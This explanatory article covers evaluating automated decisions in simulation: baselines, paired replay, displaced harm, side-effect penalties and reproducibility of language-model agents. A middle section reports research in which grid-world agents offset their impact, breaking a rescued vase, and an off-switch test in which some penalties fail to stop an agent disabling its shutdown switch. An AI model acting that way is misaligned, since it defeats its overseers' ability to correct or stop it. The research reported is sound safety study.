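# Judging automated decisions in simulation: baselines, replay and displaced risk

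## What is compared, and why a better number may not mean less risk

An automated decision is a choice that software makes without waiting for a person's approval, such as when an electric car charges or which warning a pilot hears. Engineers often test such decisions in a simulation, a computer model of the surrounding system that they can run repeatedly. To judge a decision, they need to compare what happens with it and without it, counting all the harm in both cases. Checking only whether some measure of harm falls when the software runs can mislead, because harm may rise at another time or place, or might have fallen without the decision.

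Suppose a street's transformer can carry 400 kilowatts, and the homes draw 250 kilowatts between 6 and 8 p.m. Forty electric cars each need one hour of charging at 10 kilowatts. Twenty plug in at 6 and the other twenty at 7, so the load is 450 kilowatts for two hours, which makes 100 kilowatt-hours of overload. The grid operator then installs a controller that postpones all charging to 2 a.m., when electricity is cheapest. This eliminates the evening overload, but at 2 a.m. all forty cars start charging together. They draw 400 kilowatts on top of the homes' 130, so the transformer runs 130 kilowatts over its limit for an hour. Total overload rises from 100 to 130 kilowatt-hours, but an evaluation that covers only the evening would show it falling to zero.

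Shifting car charging to cheaper hours can create a new peak in demand, which grid engineers call a rebound peak. *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks* (Hirth, 2026) reviews 44 studies of cars that charge by price, almost all of which reported a rebound peak. Hirth also simulated 100 German households, half of them with such a car. The peak moved from winter evenings to winter nights and was 260 percent higher, even after allowing for the extra electricity the cars use. This simulation kept night prices the same however many cars responded to them. When Hirth let prices rise with demand, charging spread over more hours and the peak grew by only 5 percent. The size of the rebound on a real street is therefore uncertain, but measuring demand only in the evening would miss it whatever its size.

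### The terms of a comparison

The agent is the software that makes the decisions. The state is everything about the simulated system at one moment that affects what happens next. For the street, that means the hour, the load of each home and the charge in each battery. An action is what the agent does in that state, such as delaying one car's charging until 2 a.m. tonight. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions, such as "charge when electricity is cheapest." The outcome is what follows, and harm is the part of the outcome that the analyst counts as bad, measured in a stated unit.

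Risk combines how likely a harm is with how large it is. An overload of 100 kilowatt-hours on one evening in ten and an overload of 1,000 kilowatt-hours on one evening in a hundred both average 10 kilowatt-hours an evening, but the larger overload is much more likely to wreck the transformer. A single simulated evening shows only the harm on that evening, so estimating risk requires simulating many evenings and examining the sizes of the overloads as well as their average.

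Six further terms describe the comparison itself.

| Term | Meaning | On the street |
|---|---|---|
| Decision point | The moment at which the agent chose the action under examination | 6 p.m., when the controller sets the night's charging times |
| Baseline | The action or policy with which the analyst compares the agent's choice | Every car charges on arrival |
| Branch | One run of the simulation onward from the decision point; the decision branch uses the agent's action, the baseline branch uses the baseline | The same evening and night, with or without the postponement |
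| Seed | The number that starts a random number generator and so fixes the sequence it produces | Settles who comes home when |
| Horizon | How long after the decision point the analyst counts outcomes | Until 6 a.m. |
| System boundary | The parts of the simulated system whose outcomes the analyst counts | This one transformer |

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which warns airliner pilots of other aircraft and advises them to climb or descend, makes a very small comparison of this kind. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) gives a simplified account of it. TCAS projects two futures from the present positions, one in which its own aircraft climbs and one in which it descends, assuming in both that the pilot takes five seconds to respond. It then picks the direction that leaves more vertical distance between the two aircraft at their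 closest approach. The horizon ends at that closest approach, and the system boundary includes only those two aircraft, so this comparison would leave out a third one flying below.

Katz and colleagues also report an estimate from earlier simulations that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision about eightfold when one of the two aircraft carries it, compared with an encounter in which neither does. The baseline for Hirth's 260 percent is the same neighbourhood without the price-driven cars, though it is easy to misread it as the neighbourhood with those cars charging on arrival.

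### The effect as a difference

Write *Y* for the total harm in a branch, counted over the chosen horizon and system boundary. The effect of the decision is then

*Y*(action) − *Y*(baseline).

Since *Y* measures harm, a negative effect is an improvement. On the street, the effect is 130 − 100 = +30 kilowatt-hours. If the analyst stops counting at midnight, it becomes 0 − 100 = −100 kilowatt-hours. The sign changes only because the horizon is shorter.

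The definition comes from statistics. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) defines the effect of a treatment on one unit (a person, a plot of land, a machine) as the unit's response under treatment minus its response under the alternative. Holland stressed that an effect is always relative to another cause. The 2 a.m. plan has an effect of +130 rather than +30 when compared with a controller that staggers the cars so that no overload occurs.

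Outside a simulation, nobody can do this subtraction for a single case. In Holland's example, a pupil spends the year on either a new arithmetic course or the standard one, so the year-end test gives only one of the two scores. Holland called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. Researchers usually get around it by giving the treatment to some units and not others, then comparing the averages. A well-run randomized drug trial can estimate the average effect this way, but it doesn't show which patients the drug helped.

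In a simulator, the analyst can run both the agent's action and the baseline from the same decision point, because the simulator's state is data. The analyst saves a snapshot, a copy of everything needed to restart at that point, runs the agent's action to the end of the horizon, then restores the snapshot and runs the baseline. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026) point out in *Realizing Common Random Numbers* that simulated chance usually comes from a deterministic algorithm, so the same seed yields the same sequence of numbers. In principle, both branches can then have the same weather and the same arrivals, and the analyst sees both outcomes for the same night. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) extend the technique to simulated societies in *SocioVerse2*, where they fork a population of language-model characters into separate branches at the step where a researcher intervenes.

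Both outcomes are simulated, so the result depends on the model's assumptions. Hirth's two figures for one fleet of cars show how much a single assumption about prices can matter. If the random events differ between branches, the result also includes luck as well as the effect being measured. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024) warn in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* that a purely beneficial measure such as a vaccine can then appear to increase disease. Their remedy is to use common random numbers, which means giving both branches the same random draws.

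### Three verdicts

A comparison can show a real improvement, displacement or no effect. In a real improvement, the net effect is negative, meaning that total harm falls over the full horizon and the whole system boundary. In displacement, the decision removes harm from one period, place, group or size of event and adds harm to another. With no effect, the outcome would have been the same under the baseline.

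Displacement is a matter of degree. Suppose the street's controller can hold some cars back until 3 a.m., when the homes still draw 130 kilowatts. Each car it holds back reduces the 2 a.m. load by 10 kilowatts.

| Charging plan | Net effect in kilowatt-hours of overload | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 27 cars at 2 a.m., 13 at 3 a.m. | 0 at night − 100 in the evening = −100 | Improvement without displacement |
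| 31 cars at 2 a.m., 9 at 3 a.m. | 40 at night − 100 in the evening = −60 | Partial displacement |
| 37 cars at 2 a.m., 3 at 3 a.m. | 100 at night − 100 in the evening = 0 | Complete displacement |
| All 40 cars at 2 a.m. | 130 at night − 100 in the evening = +30 | More than complete displacement |

An evening meter gives all four plans the same perfect score. Partial displacement is still an improvement, but of 60 kilowatt-hours rather than the 100 the meter shows. Published studies of shifted electricity use have found results at both ends of this table. *The overlooked price feedback* (2026) lists one study in which off-peak charging in Northern Ireland lowered the share of transformers needing an upgrade from 67 to 52 percent, and another in which new violations of transformer limits outweighed the relief during the expensive hours.

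The choice of unit also affects the comparison. The plan with 37 cars has the same total overload in kilowatt-hours, but it replaces two hours at 50 kilowatts over the limit with one hour at 100 kilowatts over. Whether the two are equally risky depends on how heat affects the transformer, which the total doesn't show.

Complete displacement and no effect both give a net effect of zero, but in the first case the decision moved the harm to other hours or other people, while in the second it changed nothing that the analyst counts. On a mild evening when the homes draw only 180 kilowatts, the forty cars can charge on arrival and the load peaks at 380 kilowatts. No overload would have occurred without the controller, so it can't be credited with preventing one. The same reasoning can clear an agent of blame when the harm that followed its action would also have followed the baseline.

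*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) studied language-model agents, programs in which a language model picks each step and carries it out through software tools. The agents did back-office work for a simulated online shop, such as issuing refunds and correcting stock records. Canale and Soulis collected 78 failed runs on tasks where the agent also failed at least two of three fresh attempts. They restored each run to the moment before its first irreversible step, repeated the agent's original action and let the agent carry on. They did this five times for each run. In 16 of the 78 runs, the agent succeeded in at least two of the five tries, though nobody had corrected anything. An adviser who had stepped in at that point in those runs would have seemed to help, even if the advice had no effect.

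Canale and Soulis dropped those 16 runs and asked 13 models to repair each of the remaining 62 by changing one action. From each model's success rate they subtracted the success rate of a placebo replay, which repeats the original action at the same step. The highest-scoring model was 51.3 percentage points ahead of the placebo. This is good evidence that the model's changes affected whether the task succeeded, because the subtraction removes the recoveries that restarting alone would produce.

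### Where the method comes from

Paired simulation developed in operations research, the mathematical study of how to run factories, queues and supply systems. *History of Improving Statistical Efficiency* (Barton, Nakayama and Schruben, 2017) quotes a 1959 paper by Richard Conway, Bruce Johnson and William Maxwell, who noticed that a computer can reproduce a sequence of random numbers, so alternatives can be compared on identical sequences. They likened this to blocking, the old practice in field trials of comparing treatments on plots that are as alike as possible. Differences between the alternatives should then reflect their design rather than chance differences in the inputs, as *Stochastic Simulation Research in Management Science* (Nelson, 2004) explains. Conway and his co-authors also noted that outputs that share inputs are correlated, so many standard statistical tests no longer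 apply to them.

The idea that one unit has two potential outcomes is older. Jerzy Neyman used it for randomized experiments in 1923, and Donald Rubin extended it to causal questions in general in 1974. Holland set out Rubin's version.

A related idea comes from research on training many learning agents to work together. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, asked how to reward each agent so that the whole system does well. One of their answers was to give each agent the system's score minus the score the system would have had with that agent's action fixed at a default. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) calls this a difference reward and notes that computing it requires either rerunning the environment or approximating it with a model. According to *The Trace Is the State* (2026), much of the earlier work assumed that a rerun needed privileged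 access to the environment. That access isn't needed for teams of language-model agents whose recorded messages make up the entire state, so the alternative can be run directly.

In *Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026), Surio, Engel and colleagues train language models that answer questions by searching a fixed collection of documents. To assign credit to a turn, they rerun the episode with a different decision at that turn, keep the later random draws the same, and use the difference in outcome as the credit.

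### The order of the steps

A comparison follows the steps below in order. The analyst makes the choices in steps 1 to 3 before seeing any results, because an analyst who has seen the results can pick a horizon that makes the decision look better.

1. Name the decision point and the action under examination.
2. Choose the baseline.
3. Fix the measure of harm, the horizon and the system boundary.
4. Save a snapshot at the decision point, and run a placebo replay to learn what restarting alone changes.
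5. Run the decision branch and the baseline branch under the same random events, and take the paired difference, the outcome of the first minus that of the second.
6. Repeat with many seeds and from many decision points.
7. Count the cases in which the decision avoided harm, the cases in which it induced harm, and those in which harm occurred either way.
8. Look for displacement into later periods, into rarer and larger losses, and into other parts of the system.
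9. Change the simulator's doubtful assumptions and see whether the verdict survives.

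## Choosing what the decision is compared with

Changing the baseline can change the size of an effect and even its sign. Suppose the street's controller has 31 cars charge at 2 a.m. and 9 at 3 a.m., which leaves 40 kilowatt-hours of overload. The table compares this choice with six alternatives on the same night.

| Baseline | Overload under the baseline | Effect of the agent's choice |
|---|---|---|
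| Doing nothing: cars charge on arrival | 100 | −60 |
| Previous policy: all 40 cars at 2 a.m. | 130 | −90 |
| Random action: one of five plans, with equal chances | 74 | −34 |
| Competent human: an engineer picks 29 cars at 2 a.m., 11 at 3 a.m. | 20 | +20 |
| The agent's own average action | 10 | +30 |
| Best action in hindsight: 27 cars at 2 a.m., 13 at 3 a.m. | 0 | +40 |

The five plans are charging on arrival and the four night-time plans from the earlier table. The agent's average is 10 because, in this state, the controller picks the 27–13 split three times in four and the 31–9 split otherwise. Its choice tonight is better than the first three baselines and worse than the last three.

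### What each baseline is good for

Comparing the agent's decision with doing nothing shows whether it was worth having the agent act at all, but "doing nothing" has to be defined. If switching off the controller also switches off the chargers, no overload occurs, and the agent's choice looks 40 kilowatt-hours worse than doing nothing. This measure of harm leaves out the forty drivers who would wake up to empty batteries if the chargers were off.

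The world keeps changing even when the agent does nothing. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a toy world in which people gradually move conditions toward what they prefer. If conditions stayed as they were when the agent arrived, they would be worth 4.1 in the model's units. People's own further efforts would add 3.7, so the value without the agent is 7.8. An agent that achieved 6 would look helpful compared with the 4.1, but people would have done better without it.

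Doing nothing is disastrous in some tasks. For example, a car on a highway will probably crash if its driver does nothing, so almost any driving looks good by comparison. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) uses this example and argues that the baseline should be a safe policy. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) argues instead that the baseline should represent what happens by default, even if that is bad, because the agent didn't cause it. A default is the right baseline for finding out what the agent changed, but it can't show whether the agent drove well. The choice of default also matters when judging harm to individuals. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) measures harm to a user against what a default action would have given them.

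The previous policy is the natural baseline for deciding whether to replace it. But a poor predecessor makes its successor look good, as in the table, where the largest improvement comes from comparison with the worst plan. Comparing the agent with a simple rule as well guards against this. Sending every second car to 3 a.m. would put twenty cars in each hour and cause no overload, so the agent's choice is 40 kilowatt-hours worse than this rule. Conversely, an agent that falls short of an excellent predecessor may still be much better than nothing.

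Comparing the agent with random actions shows whether it does better than chance, but the result depends on which actions are available. Tossing a coin for each car to choose between 2 a.m. and 3 a.m. would almost never overload the transformer, so this random baseline would beat the agent too. Marklund and colleagues raise a similar objection to a scale that some researchers use for game-playing agents, with random play at 0 and a human at 1. Random actions change almost nothing in Minecraft, a block-building game, but could be ruinous in other settings, so a score of 0 doesn't mean the same thing everywhere.

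Comparing a decision with the agent's own average action shows whether tonight's choice was better than its usual choice in the same state. This baseline can't reveal that an agent is consistently bad. A controller that always schedules all forty cars for 2 a.m. has an effect of zero against its own average, even though it causes 130 kilowatt-hours of overload every night. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) uses the agent's second-best action instead, to help laypeople understand a simulated driver's preferences. That comparison has a similar weakness, because the agent's two highest-ranked actions may be equally poor.

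Regret is the harm that the agent's action caused minus the harm under the best available action, so it is never negative. In the table, it is 40. Marklund and colleagues object that regret can't distinguish a merely imperfect result from a harmful one. On the evening in the table, the decision still prevents 60 kilowatt-hours of overload compared with charging on arrival. On a mild evening, when charging on arrival would cause no overload, the same plan also has a regret of 40 but does only harm.

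Hindsight also includes knowledge that the agent didn't have. For example, a controller might choose each night between two plans, one of which will cause 100 kilowatt-hours of overload and the other none. If each plan is equally likely to be the bad one, even a perfect controller has an average regret of 50 kilowatt-hours, because the best action in hindsight never causes overload. A fairer comparison is with the best policy for someone who knows the odds but not the outcome. Average regret in this example is then zero.

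One baseline can separate good from bad, but it doesn't show how bad. For that, Marklund and colleagues add a second reference point, the value of a world that bears no relation to what people want, such as Minecraft blocks in random positions. They call a performance *V* catastrophic to degree η (between 0 and 1) if

*V* ≤ η × *V*(unrelated world) + (1 − η) × *V*(no agent).

In the toy world, the unrelated value is 0 and the no-agent value is 7.8, so an agent that reduces the total to 3.9 has destroyed half of the value that could be lost.

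### What happens after the decision point

The baseline action settles only the first moment of the baseline branch. The analyst also has to choose who controls the rest of it.

Suppose the controller decides twice, at 6 p.m. for the first twenty cars and at 7 p.m. for the other twenty, and picks 2 a.m. both times. The overload is 130 kilowatt-hours. To judge the 6 p.m. decision alone, the analyst lets the first twenty cars charge on arrival and leaves the 7 p.m. decision to the controller, which again picks 2 a.m. This baseline branch has 50 kilowatt-hours of overload in the evening and none at night, so the effect of the decision is 130 − 50 = +80. To judge the whole policy, the analyst lets all forty cars charge on arrival, which gives the earlier effect of +30. The single decision looks worse than the whole policy because splitting the cars between evening and night causes less overload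 than charging them all at either time.

An evaluator can change one action to find out whether someone should have overruled the agent at that moment, or replace the whole policy to find out whether to install the agent in the first place. Amitai and colleagues change one action and then let the agent's own policy continue for a few steps. They chose the number of steps as a compromise, because the difference hasn't yet appeared after too few steps, and later events have more influence on the outcome after too many.

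The simulation also needs a rule for how other actors behave. If an automated car brakes in one branch where the original car did not, and the driver behind repeats the recorded moves, the simulation produces a rear-end collision that an alert person would have avoided. The error can also favour the agent. If the agent cut in front of a driver who braked in time, that driver will also brake in the baseline branch, where nobody cuts in, and the agent's manoeuvre will seem not to have affected them.

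*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) studies the same choice for programs that learn from data they collect themselves. To measure how much one observation shaped the final program, a researcher can cancel its influence and either keep all the later data as recorded or let the altered program collect new data. Rege gives an example in which the two answers have opposite signs, and proves that the second can't in general be calculated from the recorded data. The two agree when the later data don't depend on what the program has learned. By the same reasoning, both branches of the street simulation can reuse the recorded weather, but if the decision changes prices, the simulation has to recalculate how a price-sensitive household responds.

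Both approaches appear in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026), where eight simulated hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft fight a spreading fire. To train these agents, Moghaddasi repeats a single step without one agent's firefighting and holds everything else fixed, including the other agents' actions. To measure an action's full effect, Moghaddasi runs the fire to its end and lets every agent react to what it observes. The one-step comparison cannot show harm, because firefighting can't increase burning within a step. A crew can cause harm by standing where an aircraft needs to drop water, but the comparison doesn't detect this harm because the crew's position is the same in both versions of the step.

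### Doing nothing from the start or at each step

The most detailed work on inaction as a baseline concerns side effects, the unwanted changes that an agent makes while carrying out a task. A common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the agent's reward during training:

reward = task reward − β × *d*(current state, baseline state).

Here *d* measures how far the two states differ and β sets the weight of the penalty. This formula uses a baseline to influence what the agent does, whereas an evaluator uses one to judge what it did. Both uses require defining what would have happened otherwise.

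Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tested three baseline states in small grid worlds. The simplest is the agent's starting state. In one test of that baseline, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry diner. With two of the three measures of difference, the agent learned to take the sushi off the belt, because the diner eating it would have been a permanent change from the starting state.

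This problem goes away if the baseline is the state the world would have reached had the agent never acted, because the diner eats the sushi in that world too. But this baseline causes a different problem in the next test, where a vase on a belt is about to fall off and break, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent is penalized for it at every later step. Under most versions of the penalty, the agent rescued the vase, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, which researchers call offsetting.

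To remove the incentive, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced stepwise inaction, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it there, and the penalty stops. Their version of the penalty for taking action *a* in state *s* is

penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, nothing)|.

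Each *Q*ᵢ is the reward the agent could still earn if it switched to another goal *i*, so the penalty adds up how much the action changes these rewards. The agent still behaved cautiously when the goals were randomly generated.

Comparing one step at a time can miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact a moment later, and from then on it will break even if the agent does nothing, so the comparison never counts the damage. Turner and colleagues tested this with an off-switch that shuts the agent down unless it disables the switch within two steps. An agent that does nothing at the first step can still disable the switch at the second, so the one-step comparison gives a penalty of only 1 unit for disabling it immediately. Comparing with actual shutdown gives a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight of each step's reward relative to the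 previous step's. At their setting of 0.996, that is 250 units. Their remedy is a rollout, which simulates several further steps of inaction after both the action and the alternative.

| What the penalty compares | Does the agent leave the off-switch alone? | Does it leave the rescued vase safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Each action with doing nothing, one step ahead | No | Yes |
| Each action with doing nothing, with a rollout | Yes | Yes |
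| The agent's course with inaction from the start, with a rollout | Yes | No |

Stepwise inaction with a rollout passes both tests, but Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper describes a case where it fails. An agent has to leave a house to go to a shop. If it leaves the front door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The agent receives the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, because the rollout assumes that it will do nothing afterwards. Once it is outside, doing nothing means leaving the door open, so the baseline now includes a broken vase and the agent has no reason to close the door. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend using inaction from the start as the baseline.

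Lindner and colleagues object that this allows offsetting again. Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt both undo an earlier effect, but only closing the door is desirable, and Lindner and colleagues found no existing baseline that separates the two. *Low impact agency* (2023) reviews a compromise in which the agent does nothing for a limited period after the action. The agent can still offset within that period, and later effects are not counted. The review adds that undoing an old change can do serious harm, because people may have come to depend on the change.

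An evaluator can avoid much of this difficulty by counting increases in harm as positive and reductions as negative. For the door example, the table below counts broken vases and compares each step with doing nothing at that step, assuming no further action in either case.

| | Effect of opening the door | Effect of the next step | Sum | Effect against inaction from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
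| The agent closes the door | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent leaves it open | +1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |

If nothing in the simulation is random and every branch runs to the full horizon, the step-by-step effects add up to the effect against inaction from the start, because the intermediate terms cancel. The penalties don't add up this way because they can't be negative, so closing the door can't reduce the total. The signed count also gives no reward for offsetting, since rescuing the vase scores −1 and putting it back scores +1, for a total of zero. Comparing with inaction from the start therefore measures what the agent's whole course of action achieved, while comparing with stepwise inaction shows which decisions were responsible.

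### Credit for one agent in a team

When several agents act at once, an analyst may want to know what one of them contributed. The difference reward from Wolpert and Tumer measures this while leaving the others' actions alone. In a simplified form of the notation in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017), it is

*D* = *r*(*s*, *o*, *a*) − *r*(*s*, *o*, *c*),

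where *r* is the team's reward, *s* the state, *o* the other agents' actions, *a* the agent's own action and *c* the default. Rewards count good outcomes, so a positive *D* is an improvement, whereas a positive effect on harm is a deterioration.

The difference reward can be unfair to agents that duplicate each other's work. If two fire crews clear the same patch of ground, each gets a difference reward of zero because the other would have been enough, even though the patch would have burned if neither had cleared it. The difference reward still worked well as a training signal in Moghaddasi's benchmark. Over eight seeds, the burn score, which measures how much of the map burned and for how long, fell from 26.6 to 20.9 percent when agents were trained on the difference reward instead of the team's reward. The learning algorithm was the same in both cases, so the improvement came from the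 reward.

Foerster and colleagues point out that the default action can be hard to choose and that each agent needs an extra simulation. Their method, counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA), uses the agent's own average action instead. The COMA advantage is

*A* = *Q*(*s*, *o*, *a*) − Σ_b π(*b*) *Q*(*s*, *o*, *b*).

*Q* is the total future reward the team can expect, and π(*b*) is the probability that the agent picks action *b* given what it has observed. For the street's controller, with overload as negative reward, the advantage of the 31–9 split is −40 − (¾ × 0 + ¼ × −40) = −30, which is the +30 from the first table with its sign reversed. The idea is older than COMA. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* calls the comparison with the average action the aristocrat utility and the comparison with a fixed default the wonderful life utility. COMA contributed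 a neural network, the critic, that estimates *Q* without extra simulations. Such estimates can be far off, as Moghaddasi found by checking several critics against replay.

The choice of default matters less in training than in evaluation. In training, the second term of *D* doesn't depend on what the agent does, so any action that raises *D* also raises the team's reward. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) proves a related result, that subtracting a baseline independent of the agent's own actions doesn't bias what the agent learns. In evaluation, however, the baseline determines whether the agent's action counts as good or bad, so a default that worked well in training needs a separate justification.

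### A human driver as the baseline

A simulation can't use "a competent human" as a baseline until someone specifies how that person behaves. Regulators and companies have done this for driving. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, uses a competent and careful human driver as the standard for which collisions a system should prevent. Its guidance sets fixed values for how long this driver takes to notice a danger, how long they then take to start braking, and how hard they brake. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, models a driver who is never impaired and always watches the developing conflict. It has run both this model and its own software through simulated reconstructions of real crashes.

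The reaction time assumed in such a model can determine how the automated decision is judged. Suppose a car travels at 72 kilometres an hour, an obstacle appears 50 metres ahead, and every driver brakes at 8 metres per second squared.

| Driver | Reaction time | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive human | 1 second | 45 metres | Stops in time |
| Automated system | 1.5 seconds | 55 metres | Hits the obstacle at 32 km/h |
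| Distracted human | 2 seconds | 65 metres | Hits the obstacle at 56 km/h |

The system makes the crash much milder than it would be with the distracted driver, but it causes a crash that the attentive driver would have avoided. Real traffic contains both kinds of driver, so an average over all of them is an easier standard than a driver who always pays attention. Comparing the system with the average helps show whether replacing today's drivers would reduce harm, while comparing it with the attentive driver helps show whether it reacted as well as a person reasonably could. A simulated driver that can only brake is too weak a standard, because it will hit obstacles that a real person would steer around.

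### Naming the baseline in advance

The analyst should fix the baseline in writing before running either branch, as with the horizon. Rege argues that a question of this kind is incomplete until it states what changes, what happens to later events and which outcome counts. The following rules cover those points.

1. Start from the choice that somebody faces. For switching an agent on, the baseline is the system without it. For an upgrade, it is the previous policy, and for a licence to drive, a competent driver.
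2. Describe the baseline precisely enough for another person to program it. "Cars charge on arrival" passes this test and "no intervention" doesn't.
3. State whether the agent's own policy resumes after the baseline action, and which other actors react.
4. Give the baseline only the information that was available at the decision point. If regret appears in the results, label it as a comparison with hindsight.
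5. Add one simple rule as a second baseline, and report both results whatever they are.
6. If the baseline has to change after the first results, publish the original comparison next to the new one.

For the street, a complete statement might read: "We compare the controller's 6 p.m. decision with letting the first twenty cars charge on arrival. The controller makes its own decision again at 7 p.m., the homes draw the same power in both branches, and we count kilowatt-hours of overload at this transformer until 6 a.m."

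## Restoring the moment of decision and replaying it

Once the comparison is written down, the analyst has to return the simulation to the decision point and run it forward again, following these steps in order.

1. Record the run: every action, everything the agent observed, and the outcome.
2. Save a snapshot just before the action under examination.
3. Restore the snapshot in a separate copy of the simulation.
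4. Check the restored state against the record.
5. Substitute the other action for the agent's own.
6. Continue to the end of the horizon, with the agent and the other actors behaving as the written comparison specifies.
7. Score the result, and compare it with a replay of the original action from the same snapshot.

In step 3, the program can either load a saved copy of the state or start from the beginning and repeat the recorded actions up to the decision point. Repeating the actions needs no saved copies, but it only works if the simulation responds the same way every time. Canale and Soulis could repeat actions in their simulated shop because every tool there is deterministic.

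### What a snapshot must hold

A snapshot has to include things the agent can't see. In *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) replay the choices of language-model agents that answer questions by searching documents. Their snapshots hold the state of the simulator and its tools, the identity of the search index, observation buffers, counters and the states of the random number generators. The table gives a fuller list and the error each omission causes.

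| Part of the snapshot | Example | Error if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| World state | The charge in each car's battery | The branch starts from a different evening |
| Agents' memories | The messages and notes an agent has built up | The agent repeats finished work, such as paying a refund twice |
| Timers | Ten minutes left before a charger switches on | The timer starts again from zero and the event comes late |
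| Queued events | Cars already booked to charge at 2 a.m. | The events never happen, and any harm from them disappears |
| Random generator states | The position in the sequence that settles who comes home when | The branches get different arrivals, so the difference includes luck |
| Tool and model versions | The release of the language model and of each program it calls | The effect of an update looks like an effect of the action |

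If the restored state omits the queue of charging already scheduled, the replay can reverse the verdict on a decision. Suppose the street's controller has already booked the first twenty cars to charge at 2 a.m., and the analyst wants to judge its 7 p.m. decision to book the other twenty for the same time. The baseline is letting those twenty charge on arrival.

| | Overload with the controller's choice | Overload under the baseline | Effect |
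|---|---|---|---|
| Complete snapshot | 130 | 50 | +80 |
| Snapshot without the queue | 0 | 50 | −50 |

Without the queue, the first twenty cars never charge, so the load at 2 a.m. is only 330 kilowatts. Both branches start from the same faulty snapshot, but subtracting one branch's result from the other's doesn't cancel the error, because the missing cars cause an overload only when the other twenty charge at the same time.

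### Checking the restoration

Before changing anything, Canale and Soulis repeat every recorded action that preceded the decision point and confirm that every observation matches the record byte for byte. They also store a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the data) of each task's initial state. Their program does not score a task if the current software no longer reproduces that hash.

A restored simulation can match the earlier observations and still produce a different future. On the street, the missing bookings have no visible effect before 2 a.m., so comparing observations up to 7 p.m. would miss the error. A placebo replay to the end of the horizon would expose it, because the recorded night had 130 kilowatt-hours of overload and the replay has none. If the simulation and the agent are both deterministic, a placebo replay should reproduce the recorded run exactly, and any difference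 means the restoration is faulty.

Real software is often less predictable than a purpose-built simulator. In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked with agents that fix bugs in software projects, using each project's own tests to judge the fixes. Before accepting a task, they ran its known correct solution three times in separate copies, with different seeds and test orders. They dropped the task if the test results differed, which removed 6.8 percent of the candidates from one collection and 9.4 percent from another. Most of the tasks dropped from the first collection had tests that depended on incidental details, such as time-zone conversion or the order in which a program goes through a set.

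Three runs can still miss a fault that appears only occasionally. A test that fails at random one time in ten will give three matching results 73 percent of the time.

### Why language-model agents are harder to replay

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random. The agent then reads its own output, so one different token can lead to different actions many steps later. A seed can make these draws repeatable. Setting the temperature (which controls how random the draws are) to zero removes them, because the software then always takes the most probable token. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) distinguishes this randomness from randomness in the arithmetic and the server, which a seed doesn't control.

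The second kind is easy to observe. Researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab gave one model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City."

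The cause is rounding. A computer rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server batches several users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects how the chip divides up its sums. Other people's traffic can therefore change the last digits of a calculation, and occasionally which token has the highest probability. The researchers rewrote the operations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers became identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the same work took 42 seconds instead of 26.

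LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a program for running language models, adopted this method the same month. Later work has tried to make it faster. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a case in which one request for deterministic output cut the speed of the whole batch by 56 percent. Its alternative generates tokens the fast way, checks them with a fixed calculation and rolls back if the check fails.

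Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) keep most of the fast operations in *CoRun*, but process each prompt alone and then pad every batch to the same size. They also tie the random draws to the request, so that its place in the batch doesn't affect them. This produced 15 to 324 percent more output per second than the Thinking Machines approach. They prove that the output stays the same whatever other requests are running, as long as the hardware, software and number format don't change. Their test of the working system is less convincing, because it compared at most eight tokens per answer, and the Feynman answers diverged only after 102. *Vosti* (2026) adds that the server's scheduler and its store of earlier calculations must also behave consistently, since fixed arithmetic can't keep the output the same if its inputs differ.

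People who rent a model over the internet usually can't control any of this, and the provider may change the model between two runs. Canale and Soulis note that only models with downloadable weights can be held fixed. With a rented model, alternating between the two branches is safer than finishing one before starting the other, so that an update affects both. Each branch needs several continuations in any case, because even a perfectly reproducible continuation is only one of many that the agent could have produced.

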